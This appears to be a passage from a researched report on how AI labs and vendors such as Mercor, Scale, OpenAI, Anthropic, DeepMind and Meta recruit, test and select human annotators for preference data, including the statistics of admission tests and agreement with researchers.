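Labs had a separate worry, because unconfirmed reports suggested that the hackers had also reached clients' datasets and project details. A rival that reads a lab's labeling instructions can learn which skills the lab is trying to improve and how it defines a good answer.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to Mint. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data but kept its projects running, and said user data was unaffected (GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still Mercor's customers in July, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, but Meta had not returned.

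Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI assistants. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

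Meta's stake in Scale seems to have driven away more large clients than a confirmed breach at Mercor did. One likely reason is that Mercor could fix its security hole, while Meta would still own part of Scale. Mercor's experts may also have been harder to replace than Scale's annotators. Employing annotators directly would reduce the number of companies that hold a lab's data, but Mercor was attacked through LiteLLM, and a lab that used LiteLLM in its own software could have been attacked in the same way.

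### Specialists and AI judges

Scale began with a large workforce that labeled text and images, then gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. By 2025, a single annotation could cost up to $100, according to Reuters. At that price, the 33,207 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model would have cost about $3.3 million.

xAI made a similar change among its own staff. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had laid off about 500 AI tutors, roughly a third of its annotation team. xAI told them that it was scaling back generalist roles to prioritize specialists, and announced that it would expand its specialist team tenfold. Directly employed annotators can evidently lose their work as abruptly as contractors.

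Specialists are most useful where a wrong answer looks right to everyone else. A cardiologist can notice that a well-written treatment plan would harm the patient. But the cardiologist's preference has no special authority on whether an answer should be warmer or shorter, and a pool of professionals may have quite different tastes from the public.

Labs now use language models for some routine comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compared responses for harmlessness according to written principles, while people still judged helpfulness. Once the principles are written, extra comparisons cost little, so it is hard to justify paying people for easy ones.

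People also shape training by writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring responses. ChinaTalk gives the example of a lab that wants its model to make better slide decks. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practice in and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric or grade sample decks. Training then rewards the model's attempts according to the rubric. A few experts can influence far more training this way than by comparing decks one at a time, so choosing them well matters at least as much as choosing ordinary annotators well.

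Large labs generally don't publish the split between human and AI comparisons, so it is hard to say how much preference work people still do. Spending on people is one rough guide. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子, which comes to around $410 million for the first half of 2026, but that sum also covers writing prompts, building rubrics and testing models. Outlier still asked for preference comparisons in instructions that La Nación quoted in October 2026. People clearly still do some comparisons, but models probably now do most of the easy ones.

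Mercor seems to be preparing for less of the old kind of work. In July 2026, it bought Deeptune, which designs practice environments like the PowerPoint copy. It also expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge will grow as models improve (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026), but his company depends on that.

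In the table below, E marks a judgment that rests on a documented case, and R marks one that rests on reasoning.

| Consideration | Crowd platforms and marketplaces | Managed vendors | Lab's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Close if the lab keeps a small group (E) | Ranges from daily meetings to almost none (E) | Easiest to arrange (R) |
| Control over admission | Lab sets the filters and tests (E) | Vendor finds candidates; lab may set the test (E) | Lab chooses, within employment law (R) |
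| Legal responsibility | Lab handles disputes over rejected work (E) | Vendor faces most claims, but may fail (E) | Lab is the employer (R) |
| Adding and dropping people | Quick to start, but a few people may do most of the work (E) | Fast both ways, sometimes with weaker checks (E) | Slow to hire (R), quick to cut (E) |
| Confidentiality | Many outsiders see the task (R) | Exposed to rival owners and breaches (E) | Fewer companies hold the data (R) |
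| Expertise | Good for skills that a short trial can reveal (E) | Widest range of professions (E, mostly vendors' claims) | Limited to the fields the lab hires in (R) |

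## How are applicants tested before they are admitted?

Labs and vendors usually test applicants in stages, starting with checks that cost almost nothing and leaving those that need a human reviewer until fewer people remain. Platform filters come first, followed by reading and writing tests, preference comparisons with gold answers, written explanations and a sample of the real work. Some vendors add an interview. Few projects use every stage, and those that publish figures admit from 3% to 62% of the people they test. A low admission rate is weak evidence of a good test, because the rate also depends on who applied.

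### Platform filters

Most published procedures come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters could filter workers by their record on the site. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Meta team hired workers there to compare its new model's answers with those of other models. The team used the comparisons to evaluate the model, not to train it, but the workers' task was the same. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 99%, at least 1,000 approved tasks, and an address in one of six English-speaking countries. The team also required Masters status at first, but dropped that rule after finding that Masters cost more and did not do significantly better work. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. A year earlier, Anthropic's researchers had preferred Masters to the site's general workers, based on spot-checks.

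Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested filters based on workers' approval rates and numbers of approved tasks. He sorted US workers into 15 groups by these two measures, with about 15 people in each, and had them mark every mention of two particular people or things in a document and score how positive or negative short pieces of text were. Workers with approval rates below 99% did poorly at both jobs. On the marking job, fewer than a quarter of them reached the score he counted as a good effort.

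The number of approved tasks was a less reliable guide. Among workers with approval rates of 99% or more, those with more approved tasks did better at marking mentions. On the second job, the middle groups did worse than both the newest and the most experienced workers, but this may be chance, since each group had 15 people and a single person moves the result by about 7 points. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters who set a minimum number of approved tasks could use 2,500 without losing much quality, and a lower number for some jobs.

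Filters also let through many people who aren't trying. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited only US workers with at least 99% approval and more than 1,000 approved tasks. As an attention check, they hid an instruction in their test to ignore the question and select particular answers, and 62 of 200 workers failed it.

### The fairness objection to approval counts

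Kummerfeld's main complaint was that the filters were unfair. Requesters commonly asked for 5,000 approved tasks, and Amazon's own blog used that number in three of the four posts that mentioned the filter. If most of the better-paid work requires a long record, new workers have to build one on badly paid work, which he called "qualification labour".

He estimated its size from posts on Reddit, where workers said they took between a month and a year to reach 5,000 approvals, with a median of 2.25 months. He calls this full-time effort in his abstract, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in total. At the site's median wage of $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn about $500 for those hours, compared with about $1,400 at the US federal minimum wage. The estimate rests on a handful of forum posts and could easily be off by half. Still, a lab that requires 5,000 approvals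 is relying on workers having first done very low-paid work for other requesters, even if the lab itself pays well.

Kummerfeld accepts that labs have to screen people somehow and that every method burdens someone. Screening questions at the start of a task create unpaid work for those who fail, and discarding bad labels afterwards costs the lab money. He recommends giving people a short paid task with few or no filters, then inviting back those who did well. He notes that this may produce a biased sample when the task is subjective, as preference labeling is.

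Some researchers lowered their thresholds. Zhang and colleagues chose 1,000 approved tasks, citing among their reasons a paper whose author estimates that each task takes 140 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 tasks take about 39 hours.

Screening by approval rate can also be unfair, because a requester can reject good work. In *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), workers had recorded rejections by 10 of 72 requesters, and four of the ten had rejection rates above 25%. If one requester rejects 20 of a worker's 1,000 tasks and the rest were approved, the worker's approval rate falls to 98%, and the worker needs another 1,000 approvals in a row to get back to 99%. Kummerfeld worried that his results would encourage requesters to demand higher approval rates, making workers more vulnerable to unfair rejections.

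Mechanical Turk has closed, but the same objection would apply to any vendor that reserves its best-paid projects for people with long records on its platform.

### Knowledge and language tests

The next stage is usually a test with right answers. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, needed people who could decide in 90 seconds which of two answers about a long story was correct. They first required applicants to have 5,000 approved tasks, then gave them an eight-to-ten-minute reading test with five short passages and ten multiple-choice questions. The pass mark was 90%, and 249 of 400 people passed. An earlier group took a harder version with one 3,500-word passage, 15 questions and a pass mark of 85%, and 77 of 140 passed.

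Each question had four options, so someone guessing would get nine out of ten right about three times in 100,000 attempts. But a comprehension test shows only that a person can read carefully. Someone could pass it and then choose the longer response in every preference comparison.

Meta used a longer process for the annotators who wrote and judged answers for its Llama 2 chat models. Its researchers describe four tests in *Llama 2* (2023):

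| Test | Length | Content | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 50 minutes, in three timed parts | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style | 90% on the first part to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Guidelines | 42 questions | Sensitive topics, ranking answers, and two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the written ones |
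| Quality criteria | 31 questions | Grading answers and ranking several answers to the same prompt | Agreement with the team on more than 26 questions |
| Writing | At least 6 prompts, chosen from 18 | Writing full answers | An average score above 4 |

Applicants needed 90% on the first part of the language test, so reviewers did not have to read writing samples from people with weak grammar. The writing test came last because Meta's team read every answer and judged whether it was good enough to use in training. The appendix that describes the tests gives no pass rates.

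### Preference questions and written explanations

To create preference questions with gold answers, Li and colleagues had a small language model write two responses to each of 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Four of the researchers then marked which response was significantly better, or chose "neither". The team kept ten questions on which all four had picked the same response, leaving out any where the choice was too obvious to require careful reading.

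One question in the screening interface was about the best species of moss for a rock garden in the American Midwest. Neither of the two answers named a species. The first gave advice about cold winters, shade and acidic soil, and suggested visiting a local nursery. The second included a claim that moss is not a plant, a request for the user to be more specific, and a note that most mosses need steady moisture. Most people would probably prefer the first answer, but they would need to read both to explain why.

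Applicants had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time, with a "neither" counting as half an agreement. On ten questions, that means at least nine points. Applicants also had to explain each choice in writing, and the researchers removed people whose explanations were incoherent. They chose 29 workers from 1,000 applicants.

Asking applicants to explain their answers is useful because someone who guesses the gold answer must still give a sensible reason. These explanations were better evidence in 2023 than they are now, when any applicant can ask a language model to write one.

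Using only questions with unanimous answers makes the gold answers easier to defend, but it also makes the test easier than the labeling job, as with Scale AI's benchmark items in 2019. Meta's Llama 2 team collected the reference answers for its 31-question test from several team members, and OpenAI also scored InstructGPT applicants partly on their agreement with its researchers.

### What ten questions can show

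A test of ten questions is too short to separate good applicants from mediocre ones reliably. Suppose an applicant matches each gold answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least nine out of ten is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 10\,p^{9}(1-p) + p^{10}$$

A strong applicant, who matches the gold answers 90% of the time, has a 74% chance of passing. One who matches them 73% of the time, about as often as two ordinary annotators agree with each other, has a 20% chance. Someone guessing at random has a 1% chance.

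When weaker applicants outnumber strong ones, a test with these odds can admit more weaker applicants than strong ones. If 100 out of 1,000 applicants are strong and the other 900 are at 73%, about 74 strong applicants and 182 weaker ones pass, so fewer than a third of those admitted are strong. Changing the pass mark does not solve this. A mark of eight admits 93 strong applicants and 420 weaker ones, while requiring a perfect score admits 35 strong applicants and 39 weaker ones.

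The mix of applicants matters as much as the test. If half of the 1,000 applicants had been strong, the same ten questions would have produced a group that was 78% strong. The best argument for platform filters and careful recruiting is that both can improve the mix before anyone takes a test.

A longer test also helps, but every applicant has to take it. A second stage is cheaper because only those who passed the first one take it. The table uses the same 1,000 applicants:

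| Test | Strong applicants admitted (of 100) | Weaker applicants admitted (of 900) | Strong share of those admitted | Questions answered in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 9 to pass | 74 | 182 | 29% | 10,000 |
| 31 questions, 27 to pass | 81 | 47 | 63% | 31,000 |
| 10 questions, 9 to pass, then 10 more, 9 to pass | 54 | 37 | 60% | 12,600 |
| 10 questions, 9 to pass, then 30 more, 25 to pass | 68 | 26 | 73% | 17,700 |

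The second row uses the same length and pass mark as the Llama 2 test on quality criteria. A short test followed by a longer one selects a better group than this single test, with a little over half as many questions. However, the lab permanently loses some strong applicants who fail the first stage by bad luck.

Real applicants don't fit this calculation exactly, because some questions are harder than others and a person who misreads one instruction may get several questions wrong together. If Meta's 1,000 applicants had resembled the group in the table, about 255 would have passed the ten questions, yet the team hired only 29. Either most applicants were well below 73%, perhaps because many were barely reading, or the researchers rejected many people for their explanations.

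### A two-step test on Mechanical Turk

A second stage can also measure what a short quiz can't, such as whether a good applicant will do the job for an hour. Zhang and colleagues, who wanted workers to judge summaries of articles, built their procedure around this. They first taught applicants six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a summary is grammatical and whether everything in it appears in the article. Applicants restated the instructions in their own words and then rated three summaries that the researchers had also rated.

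Of 200 applicants, 8 matched the researchers on everything and 18 made one mistake. These 26 went on to the second step. Someone who agreed with the researchers on 90% of such ratings would still have failed at least a third of the time, so the test probably turned away many capable people.

In the second step, each worker received ten articles with four summaries each, and scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it captured what was important. The set took about an hour, and workers passed by finishing it. Of the 19 workers who started, 12 finished, which is 6% of the original 200. The researchers spent $514 in all, or about $43 for each worker they admitted.

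Finishing is evidence that a worker has stamina, but not that the worker was careful. One of the 12 workers submitted scores in less time than it normally takes to read the articles. Removing that worker raised the group's agreement from an alpha of 0.40 to 0.45.

The researchers then gave the 12 admitted workers a larger job, comparing pairs of summaries to see how much of the information in one appeared in the other. Eight completed it, with an alpha of 0.53. The researchers gave the same job to 276 other workers who had passed only the platform filters, and their alpha was 0.08, barely better than chance. Workers selected by the test therefore agreed with one another far more than workers selected by the filters alone.

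An alternative is to let everyone work and filter out the unreliable workers afterwards. The team tried this with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of answers across the whole group. On a loose setting, MACE kept 19% of the 276 workers, and their alpha was 0.38. The strictest setting raised alpha to 0.75 but left 12 of the 30 items without any ratings. Testing people first was cheaper and produced ratings for every item.

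Zhang and colleagues also checked the admitted workers' accuracy by comparing their answers with experts' answers on 50 randomly chosen questions. The correlation with the experts was 0.03 for workers who had passed the test and 0.10 for those picked by the statistical method MACE, so the researchers found no sign that the test selected more accurate workers. The sample was too small to show much either way, since the confidence interval for the first figure runs from −0.61 to 0.65.

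One of the 50 questions shows how workers can agree and still be wrong. The reference summary was about how rare it is for a chief executive not to speak to the press. The other summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight", and workers had to rate how much of its information appeared in the reference. The experts gave it 1 out of 5. The median score was 5 among the screened workers and also among workers vetted by CloudResearch, a recruiting service.

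### Trial tasks

In a trial task, the applicant does a piece of the real job and someone reviews it. The *SQuALITY* team hired the best third of its Upwork applicants this way. Parrish and colleagues used a trial for a harder writing job, which was to argue convincingly for both right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Of the 112 people who applied on Upwork, they invited 26, and 24 completed the trial. Each read a tutorial with ten worked examples, then read a new story and wrote ten arguments about it. Two researchers rated every submission, rescaled their ratings so that a strict reviewer and a lenient one counted equally, and hired the top 14.

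The researchers paid each applicant $36 for the trial, whether or not they were hired, which comes to about $62 per writer hired, not counting the researchers' own time. Hiring the top 14 guaranteed a full team, but its quality depended on who had applied. A pass mark keeps the standard fixed but may leave the lab short of people.

Other tests pay much less. Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments followed fair-wage standards, but their cost table lists the pay for the first step as $2 an hour. The 87% of test-takers who failed earned only $1. A lab can afford to pay properly for tests if it gives the long ones only to people who have passed a short one.

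A trial can also test several parts of the job separately. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how six Polish research institutions built a family of Polish language models. About 40% of the annotators came from the project, and an outside company, KODA.AI, supplied the rest. In the trial, outside applicants scored model responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, safety, fairness and language quality. They corrected flawed responses, wrote their own when none of the model's were good enough, and explained their low scores and corrections. The project received 70 applications and selected people for consistency with the gold ratings, clear explanations and knowledge of the subject.

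Everyone, including the project's own staff, then completed a pilot round of 100 gold items with individual feedback. Only those whose agreement with the experts reached a set threshold could begin the real work. Kocoń and colleagues don't state the threshold or how many people met it. If it were 85%, a 100-item test would pass 96% of applicants who match the gold answers 90% of the time and fewer than 1% of those who match them 73% of the time. Testing every applicant this way would be too expensive for most labs, but it is reasonable for a few dozen people who will produce a large share of the training data.

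### Interviews run by AI

Vendors that recruit professionals often begin with an interview. Bianet reports that applicants to Mercor and its competitors first take a video interview with an AI avatar. The software rates the technical depth of their answers, counts filler words and words per minute, and uses rhythm, pronunciation and pacing to judge how logically they think. Bianet describes several vendors together, so Mercor's own interview may differ in the details.

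An interview has some advantages over a quiz. Follow-up questions can expose someone who has memorized a few facts about cardiology, and a recording gives the vendor a face and a voice to check against later. Grading speech patterns is strange, though, because annotators mostly read and write. A thoughtful person who speaks slowly or works in a second language could lose points for something irrelevant to the work.

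Applicants complain that they can't tell how the interview is judged. On Reddit, an engineer who reported strong skills in coding, mathematics and physics and spoke English, French and Arabic asked for help passing Mercor's interview. People with doctorates and others with experience in AI training work replied that they hadn't been able to get a contract either, and claimed that there was no pattern in who got hired. People who fail a test are more likely to complain about it than people who pass, so these posts are weak evidence that the choices are arbitrary.

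Mercor could answer the complaint by showing that people who do well in its interviews later produce better work. Its publicized acceptance rate of 1 to 2% doesn't show this, because a company with 20 openings and 1,000 applicants will accept 2% of them even if it chooses at random.

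## Why do labs select annotators who agree with researchers?

Many admission tests score applicants by how often they choose the same response as the lab's researchers. OpenAI introduced this method for its 2020 summarization project because its 2019 annotators, supplied and checked by Scale AI, had judged summaries by a different standard than its researchers did. In 2022, DeepMind used a similar method, while Anthropic decided against one.

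### The mismatch of 2019

In 2019, Scale's annotators agreed with OpenAI's researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other. On Reddit summaries, the rates were 38% and 61%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The gap also showed in what annotators liked. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a summarization model on 60,000 annotator comparisons. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

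The researchers concluded that the annotators were not judging the quality the model was supposed to learn. But the annotators weren't necessarily careless. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, and copying usually keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions penalized inaccuracy, so an annotator who followed them had a good reason to prefer the copied summaries.

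During the project, the researchers regularly labeled results themselves because they knew they would try to label honestly. They were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing those numbers and left them out, except for the accuracy check. OpenAI's next project used the researchers' judgments as the definition of quality.

### Researchers' judgments as the standard

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) defines its task as producing short summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The researchers hired annotators because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. If annotators are substitutes for researchers, agreement with researchers is the obvious measure of how well they do the job.

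The team first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early annotators, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and the team kept those who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers. A speed requirement alone would have favored people who use shortcuts like looking for copied sentences. The researchers measured agreement throughout the project and dismissed the lowest performers.

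Agreement with researchers also affected which reward model the team used. Annotators recorded each choice on a nine-point scale that showed how confident they were. For each annotator, the team found the confidence level above which it expected choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. It then chose between reward models using only the choices above that level.

Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 73% agreement among researchers. The 77% figure comes from comparisons between summaries by one model, which the researchers had labeled most. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time. An annotator was therefore about as likely to agree with a researcher as another researcher was.

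These figures also limit how high an annotator could score. Suppose that a share $m$ of researchers would choose the more popular of two summaries. Two researchers picked at random agree if both choose it or both choose the other one:

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 = 0.73, \quad \text{so } m \approx 0.84$$

Even an annotator who always chose the response most researchers preferred would match a randomly chosen researcher only 84% of the time. Some comparisons divide researchers more than others, which can only lower this maximum.

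Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The standard annotators had to match therefore came partly from the researchers' discussions. Annotators could learn that standard only if the researchers talked to them too, as they did in training and in the shared chat room.

### InstructGPT's four criteria

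Reddit summaries seldom raise difficult moral questions, but some of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its models did. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at recognizing harmful responses. They selected people on four criteria:

| What applicants did | How the researchers used it | Soft cutoff |
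|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses | Measured agreement with their own flags | 75% |
| Ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality | Measured agreement with their own labels | 75% |
| Wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply | Rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings | 6 |
| Said for which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech | Tried to build a team that could cover many areas between them | None |

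"Sensitive" meant anything that could cause strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political content. The researchers sensibly created a special set of items for the flagging test. Annotators marked only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as sensitive, so an applicant who flagged nothing in a random sample of those prompts would have scored about 93%. Even on the special set, a score of 75% is impressive only if a fair share of the items were sensitive, and Ouyang and colleagues say only that some were.

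The 75% cutoff for rankings was demanding. If the InstructGPT researchers disagreed with each other as much as the summarization researchers had, each would have had only about a 37% chance of scoring at least 75% on a 100-comparison test marked by a colleague. A strict cutoff would then have rejected most of the researchers who wrote the test, which is a good reason to keep it soft.

The researchers selected annotators from anonymized data, so they could not favor someone whose name they recognized. They admit, however, that the final choice was subjective, because they could not score the fourth criterion. Another team with the same data might well have hired a different group.

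The flagging test and the question about cultural groups could also work against each other. Suppose an applicant flags an ordinary-looking phrase because they know it insults a religious minority, but the researchers don't know this. The applicant loses a point for disagreeing with them, even though the self-assessment was meant to find this kind of knowledge. Because the cutoffs were soft, the researchers could still hire the applicant, but only if they noticed why the score was low.

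The researchers brought their own preferences into the data, first through the screening test and then, during the main job, through their instructions and answers to annotators' questions.

### DeepMind's super-raters

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and supports each answer with an exact quote from a document. Annotators saw a question with two answers and marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it. They then chose the answer they preferred or called it a tie.

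An answer counted as "supported" only if the evidence was enough to convince the annotator that the whole answer was true. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane and quotes a description of the cartoon that names the breed. If the quote had only described the cartoon's teenage characters, annotators would have had to mark the answer as unsupported, even if they knew it was right. An annotator who relied on their own knowledge would repeatedly disagree with the researchers, and a test of agreement would detect this.

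DeepMind hired contractors on a public platform and gave them a set of quality-assurance items. Those whose preferences matched the researchers' on at least 85% of the set joined a pool of "super raters", which the team enlarged during the project. All the training data came from this pool, including 33,242 comparisons for the reward model. The researchers also rated a separate set of comparisons and used it to decide when to stop training the reward model.

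The 85% requirement is slightly above the 84% ceiling for OpenAI's summaries, so the GopherCite items were probably less contentious. The researchers may have chosen clear cases or settled the answers among themselves first, or the definitions of "plausible" and "supported" may have left less room for taste. The 85% figure alone doesn't show that DeepMind's annotators were better than OpenAI's, because it doesn't account for how hard the items were.

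### Anthropic's decision not to filter on agreement

Anthropic's researchers knew about OpenAI's approach but chose a different one. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training techniques and did not want to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let annotators interpret the words for themselves. They also expected varied data to be very valuable, and hoped that a large, lightly checked dataset would be worth about as much for the effort as a smaller, more carefully filtered one.

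The researchers still had to decide which annotators to keep. They guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses. They found it simpler and more intuitive to read samples of these conversations than to measure the quality of the annotators' choices. This method still relied on the researchers' taste, but they used it to judge the annotators' writing rather than their choices between responses.

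When Bai and colleagues later measured agreement between annotators and researchers, they called the result of about 63% poor compared with OpenAI's. The table below corrects the published figures for chance:

| Project | Selected for researcher agreement? | Agreement with researchers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, cheerful stories (four options) | No | 44% | 0.25 |
| OpenAI 2019, Reddit summaries (four options) | No | 38% | 0.17 |
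| OpenAI 2020, summaries that researchers labeled most | Yes | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI 2020, whole training set (estimate) | Yes | 73% | 0.46 |
| Anthropic 2022, conversations | No | 63% | 0.26 |

After the correction, Anthropic's annotators agreed with researchers about as often as Scale's had on cheerful stories in 2019. Anthropic's annotators judged open-ended conversations on any subject, while OpenAI's 2020 annotators compared summaries of fewer than 48 tokens after training with feedback. Because the jobs differed so much, the table can't show how much of the difference in agreement came from selection.

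Results from Anthropic's reward model gave some support to its bet on large numbers. On the same sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, as one would expect if individual annotators' mistakes partly cancel out during training. On separate comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model picked the intended answer 86% of the time. Bai and colleagues cite an average human score of 75%.

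The reward model's most confident mistakes on the test all involved honesty, such as preferring the fluent but wrong answer about US elections. Mistakes that many annotators share do not cancel out. If annotators mostly reward confident writing, more comparisons will only teach the reward model to reward it more reliably.

### The case for selecting on agreement

Testing whether annotators agree with researchers is a good way to catch people who are not trying. Someone who clicks at random will match a researcher on about half of two-way comparisons, while one OpenAI researcher matched another on 73%. If the test has 100 comparisons and a pass mark of 62, the random clicker has about a 1% chance of passing and the researcher about 99%.

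Researchers' labels can also expose shortcuts that annotators share, which selecting for inter-annotator agreement would favor. If some of the 2019 annotators were looking for copied sentences, a lab that kept the people who agreed most with their colleagues could have ended up with more annotators who did this. This is a reason to use a careful outside judge, who does not have to be a researcher. Researchers are the convenient choice because they know what the project is for and have a reason to label carefully.

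Selecting for agreement can also help labs apply standards that are hard to write down. OpenAI's 2020 instructions list six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The earlier ones generally matter more, but the instructions include no firm rules for trading one against another. OpenAI told annotators that they would "pick up" this skill through practice and feedback.

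In one Reddit post in the paper, a 20-year-old asks for advice before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with a woman he met at a festival a few days earlier. One model's summary mentions that he met her recently but leaves out that this is his first date and that he is nervous. Another includes the first date, the bicycles and his nerves, but not how recently they met. Choosing between them is difficult because the annotator has to judge which detail matters most to someone who wants to give him advice. An applicant who repeatedly makes the same choices as the researchers has either learned how they weigh such details or already weighed them the same way.

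The practice also suits labs that pay for only one label per comparison, as OpenAI usually did, since they can't take a majority vote. Where enough annotators had judged the same items, Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The vote should have reached 81% if the researchers' answers had been perfectly consistent and the annotators had made their mistakes independently. Allowing for how often the researchers disagreed with each other lowers the expected figure to about 78%.

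Three labels per comparison therefore cost three times as much for a gain of five points. OpenAI preferred to label more items once each. Choosing the right people is then important, because there are no other labels to outvote a bad one. This does not establish whether removing the people who agree least improves the reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues had suggested another solution, which was to make the task less ambiguous. Instead of choosing between two flawed summaries, an annotator could describe a problem with one of them or suggest a correction. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst, but each can usually see that the other has found a real one. A lab could then detect careless work without requiring everyone to rank flaws the same way.

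Labs can combine the two approaches. In 2025, the Polish PLLuM project asked for corrections in its trial and then required a set level of agreement with experts. Selection by agreement was therefore still in use that year, although PLLuM was run by a group of research institutions and may not be typical of commercial labs.

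## Does selecting for agreement produce better preference data?

Selecting annotators for agreement with researchers produces labels closer to the ones the researchers would have given. It is less clear whether those labels train a better reward model, and few projects have tested this. The available evidence favors screening out people who barely try, but keeping the work of the weaker annotators who remain.

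### Dropping weak annotators after the fact

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to a direct test in their work on summarization. After collecting comparisons, they tried excluding the annotators who agreed with researchers less often, but this did not improve the reward model. They also tried removing labels that annotators had given with low confidence. These labels helped the reward model less than confident ones did, but removing them still made it less accurate.

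A simple noise model can explain both results. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, which a researcher finds with probability $a$ and an annotator with probability $b$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

For two equally accurate people this becomes $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so the researchers' 73% agreement with each other again gives an $a$ of about 0.84. An annotator who matches researchers 65% of the time is right about 72% of the time, so their labels are still useful.

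The information in a set of labels is roughly proportional to the number of labels times the square of their average margin over chance. Suppose 40 annotators each make 1,000 comparisons. Thirty match researchers 75% of the time, a margin of 25 points, and ten match them 65% of the time, a margin of 15.

| What the lab does | Labels | Average agreement | Information, compared with keeping everyone |
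|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 40,000 | 72.5% | 1.00 |
| Drops the ten weakest afterwards | 30,000 | 75% | 0.93 |
| Hires ten stronger people instead | 40,000 | 75% | 1.23 |

Stiennon and colleagues tested something like the second row, while an admission test is meant to achieve the third, so their result doesn't rule out that screening applicants helps.

Under the same approximation, removing an annotator's labels helps only if that person's margin over chance is less than half the average margin, which in this example means agreement below about 61%. Stiennon and colleagues report rates no lower than around 65%, even for their weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons. If the ten weak annotators had been clicking at random, removing them would have increased the information by a third. OpenAI had already trained its annotators and fired the worst of them, so it probably had no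 random clickers left to remove. The finding may not apply to a lab that has done no screening, and the researchers give no figures with it.

The same calculation applies to majority voting, which raised the summarization team's agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, or from 22 to 27 points above chance. Three single labels on different comparisons therefore carry about twice as much information as one majority vote by three people. Voting makes more sense for gold items and test sets, where each answer has to be right.

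### InstructGPT's unscreened annotators

In InstructGPT, the unscreened annotators, who produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, while the screened annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. If screening had selected more careful people, and all the annotators had been looking for the same right answers, the screened group should have agreed more.

The gap is too large to be sampling error alone, but this was not a controlled test of screening because OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random. The two groups may also have judged different material. The screened annotators' training comparisons came mostly from similar versions of one model. The unscreened annotators took part in evaluations that included much weaker models, such as GPT-3, and people agree more easily when one response is clearly worse.

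The screened and unscreened annotators may also have differed in ways that have little to do with care. The screening test partly measured sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, so it may have selected people who notice different problems. The unscreened annotators may have shared a shortcut, such as favoring the longer response. The two agreement rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but they do show that annotators can agree often without passing a test of agreement with researchers.

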